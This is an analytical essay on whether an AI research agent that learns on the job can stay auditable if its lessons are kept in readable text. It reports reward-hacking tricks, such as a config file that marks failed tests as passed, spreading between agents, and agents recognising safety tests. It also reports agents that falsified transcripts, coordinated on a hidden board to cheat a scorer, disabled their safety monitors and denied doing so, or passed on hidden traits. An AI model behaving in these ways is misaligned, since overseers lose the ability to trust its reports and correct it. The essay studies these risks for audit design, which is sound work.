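Evaluators test a model before release on the assumption that people will use the same model afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this assumption fails for a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights as it works. Conversations with security researchers make the assistant better at exploiting software, although no one intended this. It learns that users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, and gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. An automated researcher could become unusually good at recognising tests, since designing evaluations is part of AI research.

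*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the same problem as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Developers now apply safety training near the end of training, so little comes afterwards to undo it. If an agent keeps learning on the job, that later learning could undo it. The essay compares this to people paid by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. An automated researcher rewarded for positive results might likewise become less careful about checking them.

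Freezing the weights solves only part of the problem, because a frozen model with six months of notes is no longer the system that evaluators tested. They could test the model with a large invented memory before release, but Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that they could reproduce the long process by which some memories survive and others disappear. The continual-learning essay is cautiously optimistic that behavioural tests will still be good enough for agents that learn in text.

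Text also makes it easier to find out what changed a model's behavior. Auditors can repeat the original tests on the same model with its current notes and without them. If the model refuses fewer dangerous requests only when the notes are present, they can remove half the notes and test again. If one note out of 1,000 is responsible, about ten rounds of halving would identify it. Finding several notes that cause the problem only in combination would take longer. For weights, the nearest equivalent is to save a copy of the model after every update. Testing those copies shows when the change happened but not which experience caused it.

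### What the notes leave out

A frozen model starts work with research judgment from its original training, and none of that is in its notes. If the papers it was trained on have already biased it against schedule changes, that bias need not appear in its notes. Biddulph and Carroll met this problem in an early version of Word Chain. The model often skipped the self-criticism before any learning, so the optimised prompts did not need to tell it to. The researchers had to ask for criticism more forcefully before the exploit appeared in the prompts. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in an agent's notes has therefore checked only what the agent has learned since its weights were frozen.

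The notes may also have little effect on what the agent does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering agents' stored experience and checking whether performance changed. They studied four memory systems with frozen models, in environments that included web browsing, household tasks and mathematics. Some of the stored experience consisted of full logs of past attempts, and some was condensed into short lessons. The researchers emptied the logs, shuffled their steps or swapped them for logs of unrelated tasks. They emptied the lessons, garbled them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

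Damaging the logs usually made the agents much worse, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The lessons also mattered little in ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, so the result was not due to logs overshadowing them. Having lessons helped ReasoningBank's agent, but what they said seemed not to matter much. Removing them altogether reduced the number of tasks it completed on all four groups of test websites, but replacing their text with symbols hardly hurt performance and sometimes improved it slightly.

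That is a serious problem for a readability requirement, because an auditor could read every lesson, correct the false ones, and leave the agent's behaviour almost unchanged. Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, performance improved with size, but the agents stayed much less sensitive to lessons than to logs. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed a similar pattern.

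Zhao and colleagues identify three causes. First, many lessons are too vague to guide a decision or do not fit the situation. When a Qwen3-32B agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, the most common reason was that a lesson had distracted it from the task. Second, the models give lessons little weight. In an analysis of how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, lessons contributed little, logs contributed a moderate amount, and the current attempt contributed the most in the later layers. Third, in some tasks, such as answering factual questions, the model's existing knowledge is sufficient, so stored experience makes little difference.

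The tests mostly measured success, so a lesson could have changed how an agent worked without changing whether it succeeded. In other experiments, stored text had a strong effect. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), manipulating the memory of an agent that answered multiple-choice questions significantly changed its answers. Deleting passages from GEPA's prompts reduced hacking, and deleting one bad entry in the simulated shop described earlier improved the agent's success rate. These texts seem to have been more specific than the typical lesson in Zhao and colleagues' study, in the way that "Click Next" is more specific than "plan carefully before acting".

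Auditors can run the same kind of test on an automated researcher. They could change our note from "35 of 40 gains vanished" to "5 of 40 gains vanished" and repeatedly ask the agent to choose experiment 201 again. If it proposes schedule changes no more often than before, its caution doesn't come from the note. Only readable memory allows such a precise test. An auditor should probably run it before relying on any important note.

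### Bad lessons in readable text

An agent can also learn to hack its reward through text alone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system in commercial use where a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but made the system no more precise at identifying defects. The system had only learned to use words that the judge tended to accept. Wahi notes that people can inspect, compare and restore versions of such a prompt, but that a small change can have a large and unexpected effect on behaviour. A reviewer who saw only a few new technical terms would have had little reason to object.

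Such strategies can spread from one agent to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small open models on programming problems with a test program that could be fooled. The models learned several tricks, including adding a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed and ending the test program early with a signal for success. The researchers counted a solution as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

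They then showed the small models' solutions to other models as examples, always from different problems, without changing the other models' weights. After reading ten examples from a model that favoured the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its own solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. The configuration file spread more easily than the early exit, possibly because it looks like ordinary testing equipment that a programmer would want to reuse.

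GPT-5.5's low hacking rate rose once it could see its test results. After reading the same ten examples, it went on to hack on 25% of the problems where its first attempt failed. An auditor who checked only first attempts would have missed this. The tricks also spread through a shared memory of past solutions and through plans that one agent wrote in ordinary language for another to carry out.

Hu and colleagues worked out when hacks will spread. Suppose a small share x of the solutions in circulation are hacks, and each new agent reads k of them. The chance that it sees one is about k · x. Let a be the chance that it then hacks too, and u the chance that it solves a problem honestly when it has seen no hacks. Among the solutions that pass and move on to the next agents, the share of hacks becomes roughly R · x, where

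R = k · a / u

Hacks spread if R, the average number of new hacks copied from each existing one, is greater than 1, and die out if it is less. If an agent reads five solutions, copies a hack 10% of the time and solves 80% of problems honestly, R is 0.63 and the hacks disappear. On harder problems, where it solves only 40% honestly, R is 1.25 and they spread. Hacks are therefore more likely to spread in automated research, where honest success is rare and a shared memory would contain few good examples to dilute the bad ones.

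The formula assumes that a and u stay fixed, but in one experiment the hacks became more convincing as they spread. Hu and colleagues passed solutions from one Gemini 3.1 Pro agent to the next, on problems that the model solved honestly no more than half the time. Code comments justifying the early exit became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain.

When Hu and colleagues asked agents to check whether their own code solved the problem, every agent hacked less, though most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewing models blocked most hacks, but they let more through when told that the code had passed its tests, and they rejected some honest solutions.

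Goals could spread the same way as tricks. Redwood Research imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a note about this for later copies of itself. Most passing thoughts would never reach those copies, but a goal that involves influencing the future gives the agent a reason to pass it on. A shared memory could therefore gradually fill with such goals even if they were rare at first. Redwood Research calls the danger speculative and knows of no clear example.

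When memory is readable, people can see a note like this and delete it, unless the agent has hidden its meaning in innocent-looking text. But files are much easier to copy than weights. The continual-learning essay points out that an agent whose whole acquired personality is in text could reproduce it by starting a new agent with the same files, without stealing a model. The essay still regards unreadable shared memory as the greater danger. Redwood Research suggests dividing agents among several separate memories, deleting old memories periodically, and watching for notes that agents refer to unusually often. All of these measures would also make an automated researcher lose some useful lessons.

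### More text than anyone can read

A 2026 investigation showed how quickly agents can produce more records than people can read. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning, and METR describes most as very long, often many millions of tokens.

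A transcript of 3 million tokens is about 2.25 million words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 156 hours to read it, or nearly four full working weeks. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person about a century. These estimates are probably low, because code and computer logs take longer to read than ordinary prose.

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the reading to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes that took time to discover: one overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were reading about, so one summary did not make clear that an action was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did this analysis, was also one of the two models behind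 the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading.

Even the passages that people read themselves were often hard to understand, because the agents wrote to each other in long strings of capitals and abbreviations that made sense only with a lot of context. Such text technically meets a readability requirement, but an auditor could not check it in a reasonable time.

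An auditor who reads a random sample of logs can catch common problems but will usually miss rare ones. If an agent has 10,000 logs and the auditor reads 200 of them, she has about a 64% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 50 logs and a 2% chance of seeing one that occurs in a single log.

Consolidating an agent's logs produces notes short enough to read in full, but it often loses important details, and the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested relied mainly on their full logs. The full logs are therefore likely to explain an agent's behaviour best, but people have the least time to read them. In a sensible audit, people would read all the short notes, search the logs with software, and read the logs behind any note that affects expensive or dangerous decisions.

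### Records that nobody reads and records that agents change

The agents in the Hugging Face case were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. Their improvised message board eventually held more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR worked out from the board and the transcripts that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. This was a success for readable records, but it came weeks after the attack. The board went unsupervised for more than two days before the attack began, and anyone who read it then would have found agents openly planning to deceive the scoring system.

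Some of the agents also developed a tool to falsify their records by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The entries it found were small and obvious tests. Some agents had also tried to change earlier entries, but METR saw no sign that they had succeeded.

The agents did this because they believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. A developer that starts to judge agents by their records gives them the same motive, so the more an audit matters, the less it can rely on records that an agent can alter. The agents made no apparent attempt to disguise their written reasoning, which is one reason METR could reconstruct so much, but auditors cannot count on this happening again.

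In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems that were monitoring them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent switched off safety alerts while repairing a testing system, after being told not to send messages on the company's chat application. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not done so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and could not say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, but either behavior leaves auditors with the same gap in the record.

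A developer can address this by protecting the history of the notes. Locking the notes themselves would not work, because an agent that learns in text has to be able to rewrite them. A separate system that the agent cannot access would save every version of the notes and record the agent's actions without relying on its own account. If our agent quietly changed "35 of 40" to "5 of 40", the old figure would still be there, next to the logs of the 40 experiments. Someone would also have to compare the notes with the logs while the work was going on, and have the authority to stop it.

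## Designs that combine readable records with limited weight updates

A developer that finds the strict version of the requirement too burdensome could keep the most important lessons in text and train the rest into the weights. In the best-documented design of this kind, the combination did better than text or weights alone. But an auditor must then check what the weights have learned. Reading the agent's logs is not enough, because training on them can pass on habits that no reader would notice.

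### Strategies in text, routine skills in weights

Much of what our agent learns, such as how to launch a training run or fix a common error, is of little interest to an auditor. She cares more about how it decides which results to trust, when to repeat an experiment and when to ask a person. A developer could train the routine skills into the agent's weights and keep its strategies for these decisions in text.

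*From History to State* (2026) divides an agent's knowledge in a similar way. Each family of tasks has its own adapter, while the details of the current task stay in text. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) starts from readable skill documents. A model with the full document in its prompt produces example outputs, and an adapter learns to produce the same outputs without the document. Each skill has a separate adapter, so a developer can remove a bad skill by unloading its adapter. An auditor can read the document and check whether the adapter's behavior matches it.

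A lesson can also last longer in weights than in a prompt during long tasks. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), an agent received the same summary of its progress either as a note in its prompt or as a small weight update. In episodes of more than 30 steps, newer observations displaced the note and the agent returned to the patterns it had been stuck in, while the weight update kept its effect. A developer could probably avoid some of this loss by repeating the note every few steps.

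*LatentSkill* (2026) also turns skill documents into loadable weights, and cites the skills' reduced plain-text exposure as a benefit. This is a drawback for an auditor unless the developer keeps the documents.

The division fails when a strategy looks like a routine skill. In Hu and colleagues' study, a configuration file reported failed tests as passed. A developer sorting lessons would probably have put that file with the routine skills.

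### Improving prompts and weights together

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, train both stores at once. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, maximises

J(θ, Φ) = E[ R(x, y) ], where y ~ π_θ(x, φ) and φ ~ Φ

Here x is a problem, y the model's answer, R its score, θ the weights and Φ a small set of prompts, from which the method draws one prompt φ at random. The method alternates between the two stores:

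1. It collects the problems for the next six training steps.
2. It runs GEPA on them with the current model and keeps four or eight prompts. A separate frozen model, GPT-5.2, suggests small edits to the prompts.
3. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts, divided equally among the prompts. The method compares each score with the average of all eight, as GRPO does, and updates the weights.
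4. After six updates, it returns to the first step with the changed model.

The table shows accuracy for the small model Qwen3-8B on two tasks. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output, and in HoVer-hard, it writes a search query to find the articles needed to check a claim.

| Task | Original model | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 43.7% |
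| HoVer-hard | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

Learning in text alone performed 31% worse than Fast-Slow Training, which combines text with weight updates, on CodeIO and 56% worse on HoVer-hard. These figures overstate the loss at equal compute, because the prompt-only runs used far less compute. Fast-Slow Training also matched the best accuracy of weight training alone in a third as many steps and with about half as many attempts, although each step on CodeIO took twice as long. Liu and colleagues had found that adding weight training to a text memory made results worse, but in their setup the model being trained wrote its own notes, while in Fast-Slow Training a frozen model wrote the prompts.

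An auditor can read the prompts, which grew into long lists of mistakes to avoid. One prompt, for multiple-choice physics questions, told the model to infer missing information from the units and sizes of the answer options. This is a test-taking technique, so an auditor who read the prompt would know that the higher score did not come only from better physics.

The prompts do not contain everything the system learned. On CodeIO, the trained model scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it, barely above the original model, so deleting the prompt removed nearly all of the gain. Yet a good prompt alone had raised the original model only to about 30%, so much of the gain came from the weights having learned to use the prompt. An auditor could disable this knowledge by deleting the prompt, but could not read it. In mathematics, deleting the prompt would not disable what the weights had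 learned, because almost all of the improvement from 20.0% to 47.2% remained without it.

Editing a prompt also has less predictable effects when the prompt and weights have adapted to each other. On HoVer-hard, replacing the trained model's prompt with one optimised for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%. An auditor who corrects one line would have to test the edited prompt on the current weights.

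### Training a model to keep better notes

A developer could train a model only to write and use notes, and keep the lessons themselves in text. The trained proposer in HarnessTTT comes close to this and produced large gains. But training a model on its own reflections does not always help. Tiwari and colleagues also tested LANPO, in which a model reads reflections on its earlier attempts at a problem before trying again. Its best score on HoVer-hard was 18.0%, below the 19.7% from ordinary weight training.

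An auditor could read every note written by a model trained to write them, but not the learned preferences that shaped their content. If the reward depends only on how well the notes help later copies of the same model, the notes may turn into a private shorthand. One safeguard would be to have a different, frozen model use the notes during training, and to reward only notes that this model can use.

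### Retraining at fixed intervals

Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool, has retrained its Composer model as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. In one comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

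Composer still learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so it began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor discovered the second habit through monitoring and changed the rewards to correct both. Tests of coding ability could easily miss such habits, since a clarifying question usually looks like good practice.

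A developer could train an automated researcher only on notes that a reviewer had approved, and wait weeks between updates so that people had time to test each version. The longer interval would make training less effective. Jackson and colleagues explain that training works best on data from the current version of the model. A month of research would all come from one version, so the data would be out of date after the first training step.

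The developer could also repeat some of the safety training before each release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of daily character training, which teaches a model the values its developer intends. This might restore habits that research experience had weakened, but it would not make what the model learned from that experience readable.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose a general architecture with the same schedule of updates. An agent has a core model, a working memory for its current task and a long-term memory. It learns quickly by adding to long-term memory, and only occasionally trains the core model on what has accumulated there. They argue that keeping these updates rare would reduce forgetting, and that the updates would still save the agent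 from having to look up everything it knows. They have not tested the whole system.

The proposal would make audits harder in two ways. It favours training on compressed encodings instead of raw records, and it lets the agent discard old memories once the core model has absorbed them. To preserve the records' value for audits, a developer would have to archive the originals.

### Limits on how far the weights can move

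A bounded update keeps the model close to a version that auditors have tested. *EVAF* (2026) does this by training an adapter to minimise

average prediction error + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ now stands for the adapter's weights, θ₀ for their starting values and λ for the strength of the penalty on moving away from them. The training examples include a few from the past, so that the model forgets less. If an update goes wrong, the developer can unload the adapter and recover the original model exactly.

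The penalty discourages large changes but does not forbid them, and a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures behaviour more directly:

KL = E[ log( π_new(y) / π_tested(y) ) ], where y ~ π_new

The divergence between two models is zero when they give every response the same probability. At equal accuracy, models from Fast-Slow Training had up to 70% lower divergence from the original model than models that had learned only through weight updates.

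An updated model can diverge little from the tested model on average and still be dangerous in rare cases. Suppose it behaves exactly as before on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, but on the remaining one always takes a harmful action that the tested model would have taken one time in a million. The average divergence is ln(1,000,000)/10,000, or about 0.0014 per response. For one model trained on medical questions, Tiwari and colleagues measured 0.071 per token after ordinary training and 0.059 after Fast-Slow Training, so a limit loose enough to allow useful learning would also allow this harmful change. A stricter design would apply the limit to each response and switch to the tested model whenever the updated one diverged too far from what the tested model was likely to write, which would require the developer to run both models.

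### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limit which weights can change. They replace part of one layer in a model with a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. To teach it something new, they take three steps:

1. Count how often the model reads each slot while it processes the new text. Call this c(i) for slot i.
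2. Count how many of 1,000 batches of general text also use that slot. Call this b(i), and give the slot the score

   [ c(i) / Σc ] · log( 1,001 / (b(i) + 1) )

   where Σc is the total number of reads for the new text.
3. Train only the t slots with the highest scores, and freeze everything else.

A slot scores zero if every batch of general text uses it, because log 1 = 0. Training therefore favours slots that the new text uses heavily and general text uses rarely.

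Lin and colleagues used the sparse method, with t = 500, to teach 1,000 trivia facts one at a time to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained an adapter and 89% when they trained the whole model. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. The method has not yet been shown to teach research judgment, which involves more than isolated facts.

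The developer can list the slots that changed and restore their old values, which makes it easier to undo one update while keeping the rest. An auditor still cannot read what a slot contains, and several lessons may share one. The limit applies to each step rather than to the total, so although 500 slots are only 0.05% of the pool, 1,000 steps with different slots could change half of it. The scoring protects only what the model uses on the general text, so a developer who wants to preserve a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests should include such refusals in that text.

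### Neural memory that follows written instructions

Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, let people specify what a model should learn. Their system stores experience as numbers in a memory outside the model's weights, and updates it by the rule

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t)

where M is the memory, D a new document and I an instruction in ordinary language. Our agent could receive the logs of an experiment with the instruction "Learn which changes failed on repetition. Do not learn how the scoring program works."

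Bennett and colleagues tested selective learning by building documents from false statements in different categories, such as "Angola is in Antarctica", and telling the model to learn only one category. They then checked whether it gave the false answers for that category and the true answers elsewhere. Their system was more selective than models that received the documents in their prompts or through retrieval. Those models had trouble ignoring irrelevant material, even after extra training.

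An auditor can read the instructions but not the memory, so she must test whether the system obeyed them. She would ask our agent questions that it could answer only if it had learned about the scoring program. The instructions are a weaker safeguard if the agent writes them itself.

### When an agent's logs train its successor

A developer could obey the requirement throughout a project and still move the agent's judgment into weights afterwards. Our agent tried schedule changes in 40 of its first 200 experiments, or 20%. Suppose its mistaken note then cut this to 2%. An auditor finds the bug in the evaluation code and deletes the note, but the developer trains the next model on the logs of 1,000 experiments run while the note was in use. These contain about 20 schedule changes instead of 200. The successor learns to avoid schedule changes, although every log is accurate and the note no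 longer exists.

A reviewer who reads the training text can remove false lessons, dangerous instructions and obvious cheating. *Steering RL Training* reports that leaving out samples flagged as reward hacking reduced the hacking, even when the monitor that flagged them made mistakes. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the model did at least as well as a model trained where hacking was impossible.

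Correct examples can still teach a bad habit. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model only on examples with correct outcomes and found that it hacked more afterwards. In about half of the training examples, the reasoning mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests. A reviewer might have noticed this emphasis across the set, but would have had little reason to reject any one example. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, GPT-4.1 misbehaved in other ways after training on examples of harmless hacking, even though harmful advice had been filtered out.

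Models can pass some traits to other models through text that contains no sign of those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They deleted every output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then produced numbers to train the next copy, and so on for ten generations.

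The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first student mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, a decline of about 10% per generation after the first. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of those models' outputs would pass the filter, so the typical decline may differ from this one.

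The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt (the general instructions the model normally receives), the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still shifted toward the preference. Adding one student's average shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. Auditors might use the same technique to expose a hidden habit, but Vo and colleagues knew which preference to look for and measured the shift on questions about animals.

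*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is closer to the case of an automated researcher than the experiment in which a model acquired a harmless preference for owls from number sequences. It reports that a student agent acquired its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe behaviour, after a filter had removed suspicious keywords.

It is uncertain how far the danger extends to frontier training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the training of small adapters, and Vo and colleagues note that it disappeared in that study when the whole model was trained. Early experiments suggested that teacher and student must share a base model or behave very similarly for the effect to occur. A developer might therefore start the successor from a different base, but Vo and colleagues cite a later study in which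 a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that developers cannot reliably find the responsible examples by estimating how much each one influenced the model.

The most direct check would be to train two successors, one with the agent's logs and one without, and compare their proposals. This could reveal the missing schedule changes, which no amount of reading would, but it would require a second training run.

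### Which designs meet each version of the requirement

The table assumes that the agent learns from its own research unless it states otherwise.

| Design | Strict version | Audit-interval version | Reviewed-text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies in text, skills in adapters | No | Yes, if adapters change only between audits | Yes, if reviewers also check the generated examples |
| Fast-Slow Training | No | Yes, if training takes place between audits | No, because the weights learn from scored attempts |
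| Training to keep better notes | Yes, if the practice tasks come from elsewhere | Yes, if training takes place between audits | Yes, if the practice tasks come from elsewhere |
| Periodic training on approved notes | No | Yes, with tests before each release | Yes, if the developer keeps the notes |
| Bounded or sparse updates | No | Yes, if updates wait for an audit | Yes, if all the training text passes review |
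| Instruction-steered neural memory | No, if the rule covers numerical memory | Yes, if the memory stays fixed between audits | Yes, if all the documents pass review |

Bounds on weight updates and the ability to roll them back limit the damage from a bad update, but they do not make a design comply with a readability rule. The strict version closes the retraining loophole by keeping the agent's logs out of its successor's training data. The other two versions leave it open, because a successor can inherit the old agent's habits even if it passes its tests and its training text passes review.

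*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training a model to keep better notes. This is the only mixed design here that can satisfy the strict version of the requirement. Nobody has yet measured how much it would reduce the competitive disadvantage of requiring readable records.

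## How the cost compares with other alignment taxes

Better methods have reduced several other alignment taxes. Early attempts to train models to give checkable answers or refuse harmful requests noticeably lowered their accuracy, but the best recent methods lower average test scores by at most a point or two. The legibility tax may be harder to reduce because requiring readable records limits how an automated researcher improves, so a small loss could grow with each round of research.

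### Accuracy lost to checkable answers

The older sense of "legibility tax" comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it became accurate but hard to follow. It began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

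To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's compute in the main experiment, that scores how convincing each solution is. Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
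2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect ones that do.

The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions and becomes harder to fool. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a small model can check.

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. If V′ is a solution's score from the verifier minus the batch average, the reward is

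- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. If the first is correct, it earns 1.5. If the second is wrong, it earns −0.5. The third earns −1 even if it is correct, which is less than the second earns for being wrong but fairly convincing. The reward therefore discourages methods that work but are hard to explain, and this probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

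By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as they could check the original model's, and the prover had become much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%, a performance tax of 25%. Users therefore get more wrong answers from the prover, whether or not anyone checks its solutions.

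Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this overstated the necessary cost, because in their game the same text had to serve as both the model's working and an explanation for the reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and training another to make its working readable.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check. Training penalises the translator if it changes the solver's answer. The game still has a sneaky role, in which the translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

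The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small, old model that solved 9.6% of the test problems before training. Training raised the solver's score to 57.0%, and the translator's versions of its solutions scored 56.9%, a difference of about one problem on the 1,024-problem test. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same starting model reached 22.3%.

The comparison with the ordinary game is less impressive because that game's prover had to write the proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. The experiment does show that a translator can preserve accuracy. Kim and Lee also observed that the text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found it easier to check. A developer would still have to train a second model and call it once for each solution, but could avoid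 most of those calls by translating only the solutions that someone intends to check.

A translator would not remove the legibility tax of a readability requirement in the same way. A mathematical proof can be checked on its own, however the solver found the answer. But suppose our agent learned in its weights and a translator wrote up its lessons for an auditor. The auditor wants to be able to delete the lesson about learning-rate schedules as well as check it. If she deleted the translator's account, the agent would still avoid schedule changes, because the lesson would remain in its weights.

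### Compute spent on easier monitoring

A developer can also accept an alignment tax to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The monitor is another language model, which may read the agent's chain of thought, its actions and answers, or all of these.

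OpenAI used 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, researchers change something in the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can identify why the agent's behaviour changed. In the second, they choose problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify which one the agent used. In the third, they measure a property of the result, such as whether the agent's code exploited a flaw in the scoring, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

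The metric is g-mean². The g-mean is a standard statistic, the geometric mean of two success rates, so its square is simply their product:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases the monitor flags) × (share of negative cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

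OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can happen outside the chain of thought, where no monitor can read it.

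OpenAI calls the cost of choosing a smaller model over a larger one a monitorability tax, and uses the phrase in two senses that match the two measures of the legibility tax. The first is the extra compute the smaller model needs to equal the larger one. The second is the performance lost when a developer spends the same compute on the smaller model instead of letting the larger one reason for longer. As an invented example, suppose the larger model would solve 76% of a set of problems if its compute were doubled, and the smaller model would solve 74% with the same total compute. The performance tax is then 2 percentage points, or just under 3% of the larger model's score.

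OpenAI describes the trade as slightly lower ability for far greater monitorability, but gives no percentage for either. It trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the trend. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, much like the training problems, so the trade could be worse on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also did not count the time that longer reasoning takes. A few extra minutes of reasoning would hardly slow an automated researcher that waits hours for each training run, but longer reasoning might noticeably slow an agent that makes a hundred short calls per experiment.

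Whoever runs the model bears this tax on every call. Asking the model about its behaviour after it has answered, while its earlier reasoning is still in its context, takes less compute. In preliminary tests, questions such as whether the model had used a hint made monitoring more accurate, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly. Most of the improvement came from the chain of thought the models produced while answering these questions, since they disclosed less in their direct replies. A developer can ask the questions only about suspicious cases and use no extra compute on the rest. Readable memory can't be limited to suspicious cases in this way, because an agent that has not kept its lessons in text cannot start using them as text when an auditor becomes suspicious.

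### General ability lost to safety training

The best-known alignment tax is the ability that early language models lost when developers trained them on human feedback. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. OpenAI recovered most of what InstructGPT had lost by mixing pretraining text into the human-feedback training, according to Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Another remedy was to merge the weights of different versions of a model.

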